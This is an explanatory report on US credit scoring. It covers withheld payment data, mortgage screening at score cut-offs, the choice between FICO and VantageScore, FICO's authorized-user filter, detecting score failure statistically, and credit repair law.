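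debt carried over = last month's balance − payment

new spending = this month's balance − last month's balance + payment

Ana spends $4,600 a month and carries over no balance, so her bank earns only the merchant's fee on each purchase. Ben carries over $4,500 and pays interest on it, and the $100 he appears to spend may be all interest. If their credit files leave out payment amounts, the two look the same.

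Before 2013, a bank that wanted to do this had to buy at least a year of old monthly files, which was usually too expensive. That year TransUnion began selling Trended Data, which included the results, and Equifax and Experian had similar products by 2015. Banks could use these products to find other banks' most profitable customers and send them offers, without reporting their own customers' payments.

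Large card companies then stopped reporting payments. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) measured the change using a 10 percent sample of TransUnion's files.

| Type of account | Share with payment amounts, 2013 | Share with payment amounts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Car loans | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| Mortgages | 84.1% | 99.6% |
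| Unsecured personal loans | 74.4% | 97.9% |

The share for cards fell by 53 percentage points, with most of the drop by 2015. At the end of 2022, 165 million people were using at least one card whose payments were missing from their credit files.

Among people with the same score, customers of the card companies that stopped reporting payments defaulted about as often as customers of those that continued, so the companies that stopped do not seem to have been hiding bad risks. But their customers spent 31 percent more, about $6,900 a year compared with $5,200. Knowing past payments also made it much easier to predict how much a card would earn from merchants in the next year, raising the share of variation explained from 40 to 61 percent. It hardly helped to predict profits on car loans, so car lenders had little to lose by reporting payments.

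Rivals used the new data. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad estimate that at the end of 2013, people whose card balances were all with lenders that reported payments were 0.42 percentage points more likely to open a new card in a given quarter than people whose lenders reported none, compared with a usual rate of 3.2 percent. The difference disappeared after about two years, once lenders had withdrawn the data. According to the CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, one large company withdrew its data first and others soon followed, and a few said they did not want to be at a "competitive disadvantage".

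Similar products did not have this effect in Canada or Britain. British lenders can see the shared data only if they contribute to it, and cannot use it for marketing. Canada does not let card companies use individual credit files to decide who gets offers.

The missing payment data affects scores as well as marketing, particularly newer scores that use trended data. A person like Ana benefits less from paying in full if her file does not show it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Your Credit Report Stopped Showing Your Card Payments* (2024) reports that, by the researchers' calculation, scores would be significantly more accurate if the data were still widely available. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than the 165 million figure suggests, because balances alone still reveal most of the debt that people carry over. Balances reveal this debt least well for people with the highest scores, who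 seldom default.

Card companies once withheld credit limits too. When a limit was missing, the bureaus' files showed only the highest balance the card had ever had, and scoring models used that balance as the limit. If Maria owed $2,000 on her $5,000 card and had never owed more than $2,500, her utilization would appear to be 80 percent instead of 40 percent. On the invented scorecard, this would lower her score by 50 points. Competing lenders, unlike her bank, wouldn't know the true figure and would see her as a riskier customer.

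The Federal Trade Commission required lenders that report to the bureaus to include credit limits, and the last few began to do so in November 2011. Scores rose most for the people whose limits had been most understated. Someone whose total limit had been understated by 17 percent, the average, gained an estimated 4 points or so. People whose limits had been understated also opened more cards with other lenders and fewer with the companies that had hidden their limits.

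### Loans that appear only when they go wrong

Buy now, pay later loans let a shopper split a purchase into a few payments, often four, usually without interest. According to *Buy Now, Pay Later* (Guttman-Kenney and Zhang, 2026), most of these lenders do not report the loans to the credit bureaus, although they may report one on which the customer has missed payments. A shopper who repays ten loans on time may therefore have no record of them on their credit report, while one who misses a payment may get a bad mark. Positive-only rent reporting does the reverse, since it records only on-time payments.

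One reason buy now, pay later lenders don't report their loans is that doing so could lower the scores of customers who pay on time, who might then go elsewhere. Scoring models treat these loans like other personal loans, and opening and closing several accounts in quick succession lowers a score. FICO and Affirm, a large buy now, pay later lender, have developed a score that takes the loans into account, but most lenders still use older versions and Affirm's competitors have not shared their data. The other reason, which also motivated the card companies, is that reporting good customers helps rivals find them.

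Other lenders cannot see how much a person owes these companies, and someone can borrow from several of them at once. It is unknown whether including the missing loans would raise or lower the average user's score. In the United States, users tend to have more debt and lower scores than other people, but the only academic study of the question, from Norway, found that using these loans was a sign of a good borrower.

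### Less checking above 620

A lender that has a credit score must still decide how much else to find out. A loan officer can ask an applicant why their income fell last year or call their employer, but this takes time. A lender that plans to sell the loan may have little reason to bother, because someone else will bear the loss if the borrower defaults.

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders sold most of their subprime mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities, a process called securitization. The investors who bought the securities knew each borrower's score and the terms of the loan, but not what else the loan officer had learned. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) tested whether this made lenders careless by comparing loans just above and below a score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised caution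 below that score in the 1990s, and Keys and colleagues argued that private investors had adopted it as a rule of thumb. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if their loans performed differently, the lenders' behavior was probably the cause.

"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" studied more than a million home purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006, focusing on low-documentation loans, which required little or no proof of income. On average, lenders sold about 110 percent more of these loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. Interest rates, down payments and neighborhood incomes were about the same on both sides. Yet loans with scores of 620 to 624 were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default than those with scores of 615 to 619, although their higher scores predicted fewer defaults. The average default rate was about 5 percent, so the difference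 was 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

For loans with full proof of income, the cut-off was 600. Lenders sold twice as many of these loans just above 600 as just below, but defaults did not differ significantly. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had already learned from the paperwork most of what extra checking would have revealed.

Borrowers who gamed their scores to get past the cutoff could also have caused the difference. Keys and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because raising a score takes three to six months, but a rented account can appear on a credit file within weeks. The loans with full paperwork are a better reason to doubt this explanation, since those borrowers should have had much the same incentive to game their scores to get past 600.

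### Another explanation for the cut-off

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders checked borrowers with scores above 620 less carefully because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae soon issued similar guidelines, and both companies built the cut-offs into the software that lenders used to assess applications. Lenders used this software even for loans they intended to keep.

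Such a rule can make sense for a lender that bears all its own losses. Suppose that a thorough check costs $300 on a $100,000 loan and catches one in ten of the people who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. If a borrower has a 3 percent chance of default, the check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $300, exactly its cost. The lender should therefore check everyone riskier than that and nobody safer. About 3 percent of loans just on the safe side of this cut-off default, compared with about 2.7 percent just on the risky side, where the check has removed some of the defaulters. The default rate jumps by about a tenth from the risky side to the safe side, even though the lender has sold none of its loans.

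Bubb and Kaufman tested this with data that included the loans lenders had kept, which were missing from Keys and colleagues' main data. If easier sales had caused the careless checking, the share of loans sold should have jumped at the cut-off. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for loans made from 2003 to 2007. The loan limit is the largest mortgage that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy.

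| Loans and cut-off | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Within the loan limit, at 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Within the loan limit, at 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Above the loan limit, at 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Above the loan limit, at 660 | +3.2 | no significant change |

The jump in defaults at 620 was large even where the share of loans sold hardly changed. The cut-off also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

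In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig replied with data on both sold and kept loans. They found that securitization affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime borrowers, through both the share of loans sold and how quickly lenders could sell them. Bubb and Kaufman object to looking at low-documentation loans separately, because deciding how much paperwork to require is part of screening. The share of low-documentation loans jumps at a score of 620, and that alone makes the loans on either side differ.

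Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the cut-off seems more convincing. But both sides agree that lenders examined applicants less carefully if they scored 620 or higher, and that the resulting loans were worse than loans to people who had scored slightly lower. Whichever explanation is right, anyone who relied on the score when buying the loans would have been misled.

### Information that the score left out

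Lenders can also make a score less accurate far from any cut-off. Imagine 1,000 applicants with identical credit files and a score of 640. Of these, 900 have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, and 100 are about to lose their jobs and have a 40 percent chance. A lender that calls employers turns away the 100, so 5 percent of its borrowers with a score of 640 default. A model fitted to its records predicts the same rate for the next 1,000 such applicants. If the lender has since stopped calling employers, it lends to all of them, and 85 default instead of the predicted 50. The prediction is wrong even though nobody has gamed a credit file and the files are as accurate as before.

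Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages that lenders made and sold from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. Rates no longer reflected what else a loan officer knew about a borrower's credit, and they became worse predictors of default. A model fitted to loans from years when lenders sold few of them predicted too few defaults in later years, particularly among borrowers for whom unreported information was most valuable. Rajan explained in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that the models had not accounted for changes in lenders' incentives to collect such information.

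Falling house prices also caused many of these defaults, and a model fitted in good years would have missed those no matter how carefully lenders had checked. Prices don't seem to be the whole explanation, since the model did worst where personal knowledge of the borrower mattered most. But falling prices may also have hurt those borrowers most.

Refitting the model to recent loans would correct the average error, but it could not recover the information lenders had stopped collecting. In the example, a refitted model would assign an 8.5 percent risk to everyone with a score of 640, which is too high for 900 applicants and far too low for the other 100.

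### Choosing which score to use

A lender that keeps a mortgage wants an accurate score, but one that sells it to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has a reason to want a high score, because the score affects whether they will buy the loan and on what terms. The buyer then relies on the score, and the lender's position is more like the borrower's.

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to use the classic version of FICO. On July 8, 2025, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) announced that lenders could use either classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, though they would still need reports from all three bureaus. Four months later, lenders still couldn't use VantageScore 4.0 because they were waiting for a table of fees based on it, according to Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025). A limited rollout began in April 2026, and on September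 9 the two companies opened VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders, according to the FHFA's *Credit Scores*. The other new model, FICO 10T, was not yet available for loans sold to Fannie Mae as of June.

The government's main argument for choice is that competition will lower costs. Inman reported that Fair Isaac's price increases had worried the mortgage industry, and MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* quoted the head of the Mortgage Bankers Association as saying that it had "long advocated for greater competition". VantageScore (2026), which has an interest in the figure, puts the savings for consumers and lenders at more than $1 billion. Choice may also help some borrowers. The Mortgage Reports points out that an applicant whose FICO score is a few points below a lender's cut-off now has a second chance to qualify.

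The argument against choice is that bad risks get this second chance too. Lenders can look at both scores and use the higher, just as an AI developer might try several evaluators and publish the best result. Something similar happened in 1995, after Freddie Mac adopted its FICO cut-offs. Fannie Mae was suddenly "besieged" by loans that met its own rules but that Freddie Mac had often already rejected, according to a history that Bubb and Kaufman quote. Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cut-offs.

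### What the higher of two scores adds

Suppose each score equals the borrower's true quality plus a random error, and that the two errors, e₁ and e₂, are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A lender that takes the higher score gets the larger error, which is

max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference e₁ − e₂ has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The second term therefore averages

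½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

If σ is 20 points, taking the higher score adds about 11 points on average, even though neither score is biased. This matters most for borrowers near a cut-off. The table shows a borrower's chance of passing a cut-off of 620.

| Score the borrower deserves | Chance with one score | Chance with the higher of two |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 2% | 4% |
| 600 | 16% | 29% |
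| 610 | 31% | 52% |
| 640 | 84% | 97% |

The errors are not independent, because both companies score the same credit files. A false late payment or a rented account may distort both scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average gain falls to 0.25σ, or about 5 points.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can correct for part of this. Separate fee tables for FICO and VantageScore can allow for general differences between them, such as one running higher. If every lender used the higher score, the two companies could also subtract the average gain from everyone's score. They would lose no accuracy, because the higher of two independent scores varies less around its average than a single score does (a standard deviation of 16.5 points instead of 20). This correction fails if only some lenders compare scores, just as it fails if only some borrowers game theirs. If half of lenders do, subtracting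 the average gain leaves their borrowers' scores about 5.6 points too high and everyone else's about 5.6 points too low.

Lenders that don't compare scores would then lose customers to those that do, so most might buy both scores for every applicant. That would use up some of the savings from competition. Lenders that buy both would do better to average them than to take the higher one. If the two scores' errors are independent, the average has no upward bias and a standard deviation of only 14 points. But if every loan needed both scores, neither company would have to compete for a lender's business.

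## Score revisions and how well scores still predict

A scoring formula stays the same until its owner releases a new version and lenders switch to it. Both steps can take years, while a trick that works can spread in months. FICO's response to rented accounts, the clearest case of a scoring company trying to close a loophole, took more than a year and a half, and the company abandoned its first plan along the way.

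### Dropping authorized users, then restoring them

In May 2007 Fair Isaac (now FICO) promised a new version of its main score that would predict 5 to 15 percent better, with the largest gains for new accounts, subprime borrowers and thin files. On June 5 it added that this version, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts, as Inman (2007) reported. Major lenders had asked for this change because credit repair firms were selling authorized-user status to inflate applicants' scores. Lenders expected to get FICO 08 in September.

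Ignoring authorized-user accounts would stop people from raising their scores by renting one, but it would also take that history away from people who had been added to an account legitimately. A Fair Isaac spokesman told American Banker that about 75 percent of the 165 million consumers with credit reports would see no effect, which left more than 40 million who might. John Ulzheimer, a former Fair Isaac manager who had moved to the website Credit.com, put the number at 65 to 70 million. He thought that 2 to 2.5 million people could lose their scores altogether, presumably because they had little else in their files. The spokesman expected modest changes for most people, and higher scores for those attached to a relative with a bad record, but he acknowledged that cardholders' children might find it harder to establish credit.

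The announcement had some effect before the new score existed, as several firms that had sold authorized-user status disappeared or became hard to reach. In November 2007 American Banker reported that a dispute with one of the bureaus could delay the new score's release, and the Washington Post reported that Experian had no firm timetable, according to The Credit Scoring Site's *Appendix* (2007), a critic's collection of press reports. Fair Isaac could not release a score without the bureaus, which run the formula on their files, but the bureaus had launched the rival VantageScore a year earlier and were in litigation with Fair Isaac. Meanwhile, Kiplinger's magazine pointed out that people with rented accounts could still apply for loans under the old formula.

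American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* reported that in 2008 some lenders told Fair Isaac the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to support authorized-user accounts, especially when they assessed a spouse. A score that ignored all authorized users would ignore spouses too. The objection was weaker than it sounds, because the rule binds lenders, and VantageScore and TransUnion's own risk score already left these accounts out. A lender could have used such a score and considered a spouse's accounts separately, but that would have added a step for every married applicant.

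At a House subcommittee hearing on credit scores on July 29, 2008, Fair Isaac vice president Thomas Quinn testified that the company had consulted the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Trade Commission and would keep counting authorized-user accounts after all. He said its scientists had found a way to do so while "materially reducing the negative impact" of piggybacking. The members who questioned him did not ask how the method worked. When one asked how a high school student could build a credit history, Quinn mentioned becoming an authorized user (hearing transcript: House Committee on Financial Services, *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores*, 2008).

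Two days later, FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* (2008) announced the change, described the method as patent-pending, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users. The new score, now known as FICO 8, came out in early 2009.

### A secret filter

FICO has not explained how its filter tells a rented account from a family one. The formula scores one file at a time, so it cannot check whether the same card appears in a dozen strangers' files, as SentiLink advises lenders to do. It presumably looks for accounts that do not fit the rest of the file, such as a 20-year-old card with a large limit in the file of someone with three debts in collection. A son who has debts in collection and is on his mother's card could fit the same pattern.

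Because most authorized users are honest, even a good filter will flag mostly honest people. Suppose there are 50 million legitimate users and 300,000 renters, and the filter flags 80 percent of the renters and 5 percent of the legitimate users (both percentages are invented). It will flag 240,000 renters and 2.5 million legitimate users, or about ten legitimate users for every renter. This is a reason to reduce the points for a suspicious account instead of removing them all. FICO claims only that its filter reduces the effect of renting.

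Secrecy makes the filter harder to evade, because a broker who knew the rule would choose accounts that passed it. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing how many renters get through or how many relatives lose points. At the hearing, Representative Jackie Speier complained that the FICO formula was "guarded more rigorously than Fort Knox".

FICO's own statements about how much added accounts can raise a score are hard to reconcile. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reported that an authorized-user account could add as much as 400 points in versions before FICO 08. But FICO later ran simulations for a Federal Trade Commission case against a credit repair organization, and they showed that adding good accounts to low-scoring files rarely lifted scores into the 700s quickly. The Federal Reserve Board's simulation found an average gain of about 35 points,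 so 400 must be an extreme case.

The trade in rented accounts has survived the filter, judging by the 112 marketplaces and brokers that SentiLink counted. The filter may miss many rented accounts, buyers may not know it exists, or they may be applying to lenders who still use an older score.

### What later versions changed

Most revisions since FICO 8 have had more to do with accuracy and fairness than with gaming.

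| Version | Released | Main changes | Mostly addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO 8 | 2009 | Gives fewer points for authorized-user accounts that look rented | Gaming |
| VantageScore 3.0 | 2013 | Ignores debts in collection once the borrower has paid them | Fairness |
| FICO 9 | 2014 | Ignores paid collections, counts unpaid medical debts less, counts rent if reported | Fairness and accuracy |
| VantageScore 4.0 | 2017 | Uses trended data, counts medical debts less | Accuracy |
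| FICO 10 | 2020 | Fits the formula to newer files | Accuracy |
| FICO 10T | 2020 | Also uses trended data | Accuracy, with some protection against gaming |

Medical debt was already an issue in 2008. Representative Gresham Barrett, who had run a furniture store in South Carolina, told the hearing that almost every credit report he pulled had a medical bill on it, even those of customers who always paid. TransUnion's witness replied that the company's newest score left medical collections out. If medical collections do little to predict whether a person will repay a loan, leaving them out makes the score fairer and more accurate.

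The decision to ignore paid collections is harder to classify. Under the older formulas, a borrower who paid off an old debt in collection gained little, because the collection stayed on the file and still counted. VantageScore 3.0 and FICO 9 ignore paid collections, so paying can raise the borrower's score. Unlike sending a credit clinic's letter, this costs real money, and the collector gets what it is owed. But a person who pays a three-year-old phone bill to qualify for a mortgage has not necessarily become a better risk.

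Scoring companies have also had to respond to lenders. When a card company withheld a card's limit, FICO used the card's highest balance instead because it found in its data that this was predictive. VantageScore left the card out of its utilization calculation so that the lender's decision would not hurt the customer.

Trended data makes it harder to raise a score by briefly lowering a balance. Ben, the invented cardholder who normally owes 92 percent of his limit, gained 100 points on a snapshot score by lowering his balance to 48 percent for one month. If the scorecard used his average utilization over 24 months, that average would fall only from 92 to 90.2 percent, and he would stay in the bottom band. Someone who has really paid off a large debt would also have to wait longer for the points, unless the formula rewarded a falling balance.

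Most of the evidence on how much these versions help comes from the companies that sell them. FICO says lenders using FICO 10T could approve 5 percent more mortgages without taking on more risk, and DS News reported FICO's estimate that the score could cut mortgage defaults by 17 percent. Both figures presumably describe the same improvement, since a lender can either approve more people at the old default rate or approve the same number and have fewer defaults.

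Outsiders can now check such claims. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released past FICO 10T scores for loans acquired from April 2013 to September 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie, Freddie Open FICO Score 10T Data Ahead Of Credit Score Modernization* (2026). But the data cover only people who got a mortgage, and hardly any of them had a reason to game FICO 10T, because their mortgage lenders were using another score. In the terms of the worked example above, a check against these data tests the score on unmanipulated files, where a score looks best.

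### The records the bureaus deleted in 2017

The bureaus can also change scores without any new formula. In July 2017 Equifax, Experian and TransUnion removed all civil judgments and about half of all tax liens from their files, and they removed the remaining liens by the following April. The change followed a settlement with state attorneys general over errors in credit reports. Court records often lacked a Social Security number or a date of birth, so a bureau could attach one person's unpaid judgment to someone else with the same name. The new standard required a public record to include a name, an address and at least one of those two identifiers.

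Removing these records made the files more accurate for people who had somebody else's judgment on their record, but less informative about people who had ignored a court order to pay. Those people's scores rose although nothing about them had changed. FICO expected most of the increases to be under 20 points. About one person in fifteen had a record removed, so even if all of them had gained 20 points, the national average would have risen by little more than 1 point.

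### Why mortgage lenders kept the old scores

A lender that wanted to sell its mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to use the version of FICO they required, which predates FICO 8 and its filter. The two companies had relied on that version, Classic FICO, for nearly 20 years when the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Barrett argued in 2008 that the market would keep credit scores reliable because lenders would stop using a score that failed to predict, but the mortgage market has not worked that way.

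The FHFA first planned to require both new scores on every loan, starting in early 2024. After the industry and members of Congress objected, it moved the date to late 2025, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. It then dropped that requirement and let lenders choose between the scores. It opened VantageScore 4.0 to 21 approved lenders in April 2026 and to all lenders in September. That month, 37 percent of the conventional loan applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software carried a VantageScore 4.0, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026).

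FICO 10T will take longer, although more than 70 mortgage lenders had signed up for it by July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new scores from January 1, 2027. For loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the FHFA plans a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028. It intends to retire Classic FICO at that point (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). The agency calls these dates targets. If it meets them, FICO 10T will be eight years old when most mortgage lenders can use it. VantageScore has already released version 5.0.

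The delay has practical causes. A score of 620 on one version does not mean the same risk as 620 on another, so everyone whose rules depend on the score must revise them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have to update their underwriting software, their fees and their requirements for mortgage insurers. Investors in mortgage securities need to know how a pool of loans with the new scores compares with earlier pools. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the industry was still drawing up such comparisons. FICO tried to make FICO 8 easy to adopt by keeping the old range of 300 to 850 and the old reason codes, but lenders still had to work out where to set their new cut-offs.

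The same person's score can differ a lot between scoring models. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Mortgage Professional America about borrowers with a FICO score of about 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A loan originator said that people with extensive credit histories, including her, tended to score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO. Neither example shows which score is right.

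In a HUD press release, FHFA Director William Pulte said the new models would help millions of responsible American renters qualify for mortgages. The models count rent only if someone reports it, and TransUnion estimates that this happens for 13 percent of consumers.

### Why average scores say little about gaming

The average FICO score fell to 686 in 2009, after the financial crisis, and reached 700 in 2017. FICO reported an average of 716 during the pandemic. The average peaked at 718 in 2023 and has fallen slightly since. Other explanations account for the rise of about 30 points better than the idea that millions of people learned to game the score.

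The end of the recession is probably the most important reason scores rose. People found work, fell behind less often and borrowed more cautiously. Foreclosures disappear from a credit file after seven years, so those from 2008 to 2010 were gone by 2017. The bureaus also deleted liens and judgments, and in 2022 and 2023 they removed many medical debts.

Pandemic relief also raised scores. A law that Congress passed in March 2020 required lenders that let customers skip payments to keep reporting their accounts as current if they had been current before. The government also paused payments on federal student loans and sent out checks, which many people used to pay down their cards. Some of the increase in scores was real improvement, since a person with less debt is more likely to repay the next loan, but some of it only hid borrowers' difficulty repaying. When missed student loan payments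 began to appear in credit files again in early 2025, many borrowers lost more than 100 points.

Renting accounts cannot have raised the average score much. If 300,000 people bought tradelines and each gained 35 points, the average across 225 million people would rise by 0.05 points. Even with ten times as many buyers, it would rise by only half a point. Nobody has a comparable figure for credit repair, since the bureaus do not know how many of the entries they delete were true.

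### Reading default rates by score band

Default rates by score band are more useful than average scores for detecting gaming, because gaming should raise the default rate among people with a given score. But other things raise it too. Suppose 100 people, each with a 20 percent risk of default, move from a low band to a high one where the default rate is below 20 percent. The high band's default rate will be expected to rise whether those people rented accounts or a bureau deleted their tax liens.

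| | Low band | High band | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 of 1,000 default (30%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 7.5% |
| After 100 people move up | 280 of 900 (31.1%) | 470 of 9,100 (5.2%) | 7.5% |
| Recession instead, with a tenth more defaults | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 495 of 9,000 (5.5%) | 8.25% |

When the 100 people move up, the default rate rises in both bands, although nobody has become more likely to default, because they were better risks than the rest of the low band and worse risks than the rest of the high one. A recession also raises the rate in both bands, but it raises the overall rate as well. An analyst who sees only the rates for each band could mistake a recession for people moving up, or the reverse, and both can happen at once. To separate the two effects, the analyst has to compare people who recently moved up with others in the same band, as Hu and colleagues did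 with home buyers.

There is little public data on default rates, and Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*, note that no law requires scoring companies to report how well their scores perform. Fair Isaac's 2007 figure of about 40 percent for borrowers below 520 counted only new accounts. Albanesi and Vamossy found default rates of 68 percent for deep subprime borrowers, 44 percent for subprime and 22 percent for near-prime. They counted a default on any debt, old or new, and their data include the financial crisis, so the higher rates are not evidence that scores got worse.

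There is better evidence that scores have failed in unusual times. Earlier work by Albanesi and others found that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores during the housing crisis of 2007 to 2009. Falling house prices are the most likely reason. Judging by the home buyers who had just moved up a band, gaming also had an effect, but it cannot explain why these delinquencies were concentrated in those years.

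### How many people the score misplaces

Albanesi and Vamossy tested a widely used credit score, which they do not name, against their own model. They had Experian files on a nationally representative panel of a million households from 2004 to 2015. Their model combines a neural network with many decision trees that correct one another's errors. It uses 79 characteristics from the credit file to predict whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years, the same outcome that ordinary scores predict. They fitted the model to one quarter's files and tested it on files from two years later, so that it used only information a lender would have had. For example, they fitted a model to files from the spring of 2006 to make the predictions for the spring of 2008.

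They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who does not default above a randomly chosen person who does. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The credit score averaged about 85 percent and dropped notably in the crisis, while their model averaged about 91 percent and stayed stable.

They also estimated that the credit score puts 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category.

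| Category by credit score | Share in the wrong category |
|---|---|
| Subprime | 47% |
| Near-prime | 70% |
| Super-prime | 26% |
| Everyone | 41% |

Near-prime borrowers are misclassified most often, probably partly because their category is narrow and lies between two others, so a small error can put someone in the wrong one. Among subprime borrowers, who made up 21 percent of the population, 22 percent behaved like near-prime borrowers and 15 percent like deep subprime ones. The score was less accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and the new model's improvement over it was largest for these groups.

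These results do not measure gaming, and a score can misplace people for many other reasons. But the categories that a rented account or a credit builder loan can improve explained less of the variation in the new model than in the credit score. Length of credit history explained 8 percent rather than 15, and credit mix explained 5 percent rather than 10. The simplest explanation is that these categories were never very good evidence about young borrowers, who have short histories however carefully they pay.

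The new model relied much more on amounts owed, which explained 49 percent of the variation in its rankings, compared with 30 percent for the credit score. If lenders adopted it, borrowers would have more reason to pay down a card just before applying. Frankel and Kartik suggest putting less weight on utilization for this reason. The model's 91 percent accuracy was measured before any borrower had tried to improve their ranking under it, and it would probably fall once people did.

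The comparison also favors the new model because Albanesi and Vamossy refitted it for every quarter they tested, while a commercial score may keep the same formula for many years. Some of the six-point gap therefore reflects newer data rather than a better method, though they do not measure how much. Scoring companies also accept constraints that reduce accuracy. For example, they may require that an extra late payment never raises a score, so that the reasons they give applicants make sense.

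### Why a scoring company can find out that its score is failing

A credit scoring company can still learn that its score has become less accurate, because defaults are common and show up soon. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, 18.4 percent of people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 files would include about 1,840 people who defaulted.

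The number of cases needed to detect a change follows from a short calculation. If a share p of loans normally goes bad, the share in a sample of n loans will typically miss p, by chance alone, by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An analyst who wants a rise of size d to be three times as large as this typical error needs

n = 9p(1 − p)/d²

| Usual rate of bad outcomes | Rate after the change | Cases needed |
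|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 170 |
| 5% | 6% | about 4,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 9 million |

A large card company opens far more than 4,300 accounts in a single score band, so it can detect when 6 percent go bad instead of 5. The same check on an AI system whose worst failures happen once in a million uses would need millions of well-recorded uses.

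Once the company sees the decline, it can refit the formula to newer files. If borrowers have learned to inflate some characteristic, people with good values for it will have defaulted more often than before, so the new formula will give it fewer points.

Small-scale gaming can escape this check. If the 300,000 buyers of rented accounts defaulted 20 percentage points more often than their scores imply, they would add only about 0.03 points to a national default rate of 18.4 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 19 million files, and a slight change in unemployment would have a much larger effect. A scoring company would have to look specifically at people with short credit histories and one very old authorized-user account, because these buyers make up a larger share of that group.

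The recorded outcomes can also be wrong, because the company learns who defaulted from the same files that borrowers and lenders try to change. If a credit repair clinic gets a 90-day late payment deleted before the model builder checks who has defaulted, that customer counts as a good borrower. Pandemic rules kept some missed payments out of the files, so those borrowers also counted as good. Refitting the formula to this data treats both groups as safe. A lender can avoid this error for its own loans, because it knows who has paid, but it sees its customers' other debts only through the bureaus.

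Finally, refitting is slow. The company needs two years of outcomes and time to build and test the formula, and then lenders have to adopt it. Lenders were complaining about rented accounts by the first half of 2007, and FICO 8, with its filter for them, was on sale by early 2009. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not accept any score newer than Classic FICO until April 2026.

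## Laws on credit repair and rules for sound scoring

A scoring company can give fewer points for a rented account, but it cannot stop anyone from selling one. Congress and regulators have more power over sellers and have written rules for firms that charge people to raise their scores. Separate rules set out how lenders should check that a score still predicts repayment.

### Payment after the work

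The *Credit Repair Organizations Act*, which Congress passed in 1996, covers almost anyone who takes money to improve a person's credit record or to advise on doing so. It exempts nonprofits, banks, credit unions, and lenders that are restructuring a customer's own debt to them. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may make a misleading statement about a consumer's creditworthiness to a bureau or lender, or advise the consumer to make one.
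- Nobody may alter a consumer's identification to hide accurate bad entries.
- The firm may not take any money for a service before it has fully performed it.
- The firm needs a signed contract that gives the total cost and an estimated completion date. It must wait three business days before starting work, and the customer can cancel free of charge in that time.
- The firm must tell the customer in writing that nobody has a right to the removal of accurate, current and verifiable information.

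A firm that breaks the law owes the customer at least what the customer paid, and any waiver of these rights is void.

The ban on misleading statements would put an end to the typical credit clinic if someone could enforce it letter by letter. But to prove that one letter was misleading, a prosecutor has to show that the debt was real and that the firm knew or should have known it. A clinic may send thousands of letters a month. The date of a payment, by contrast, is on a bank statement. Making the firm wait also shifts the risk of failure from the customer to the firm, which fits the law's stated purpose of protecting customers, especially those with little money. (The same lever is available for firms that prepare companies for AI audits.)

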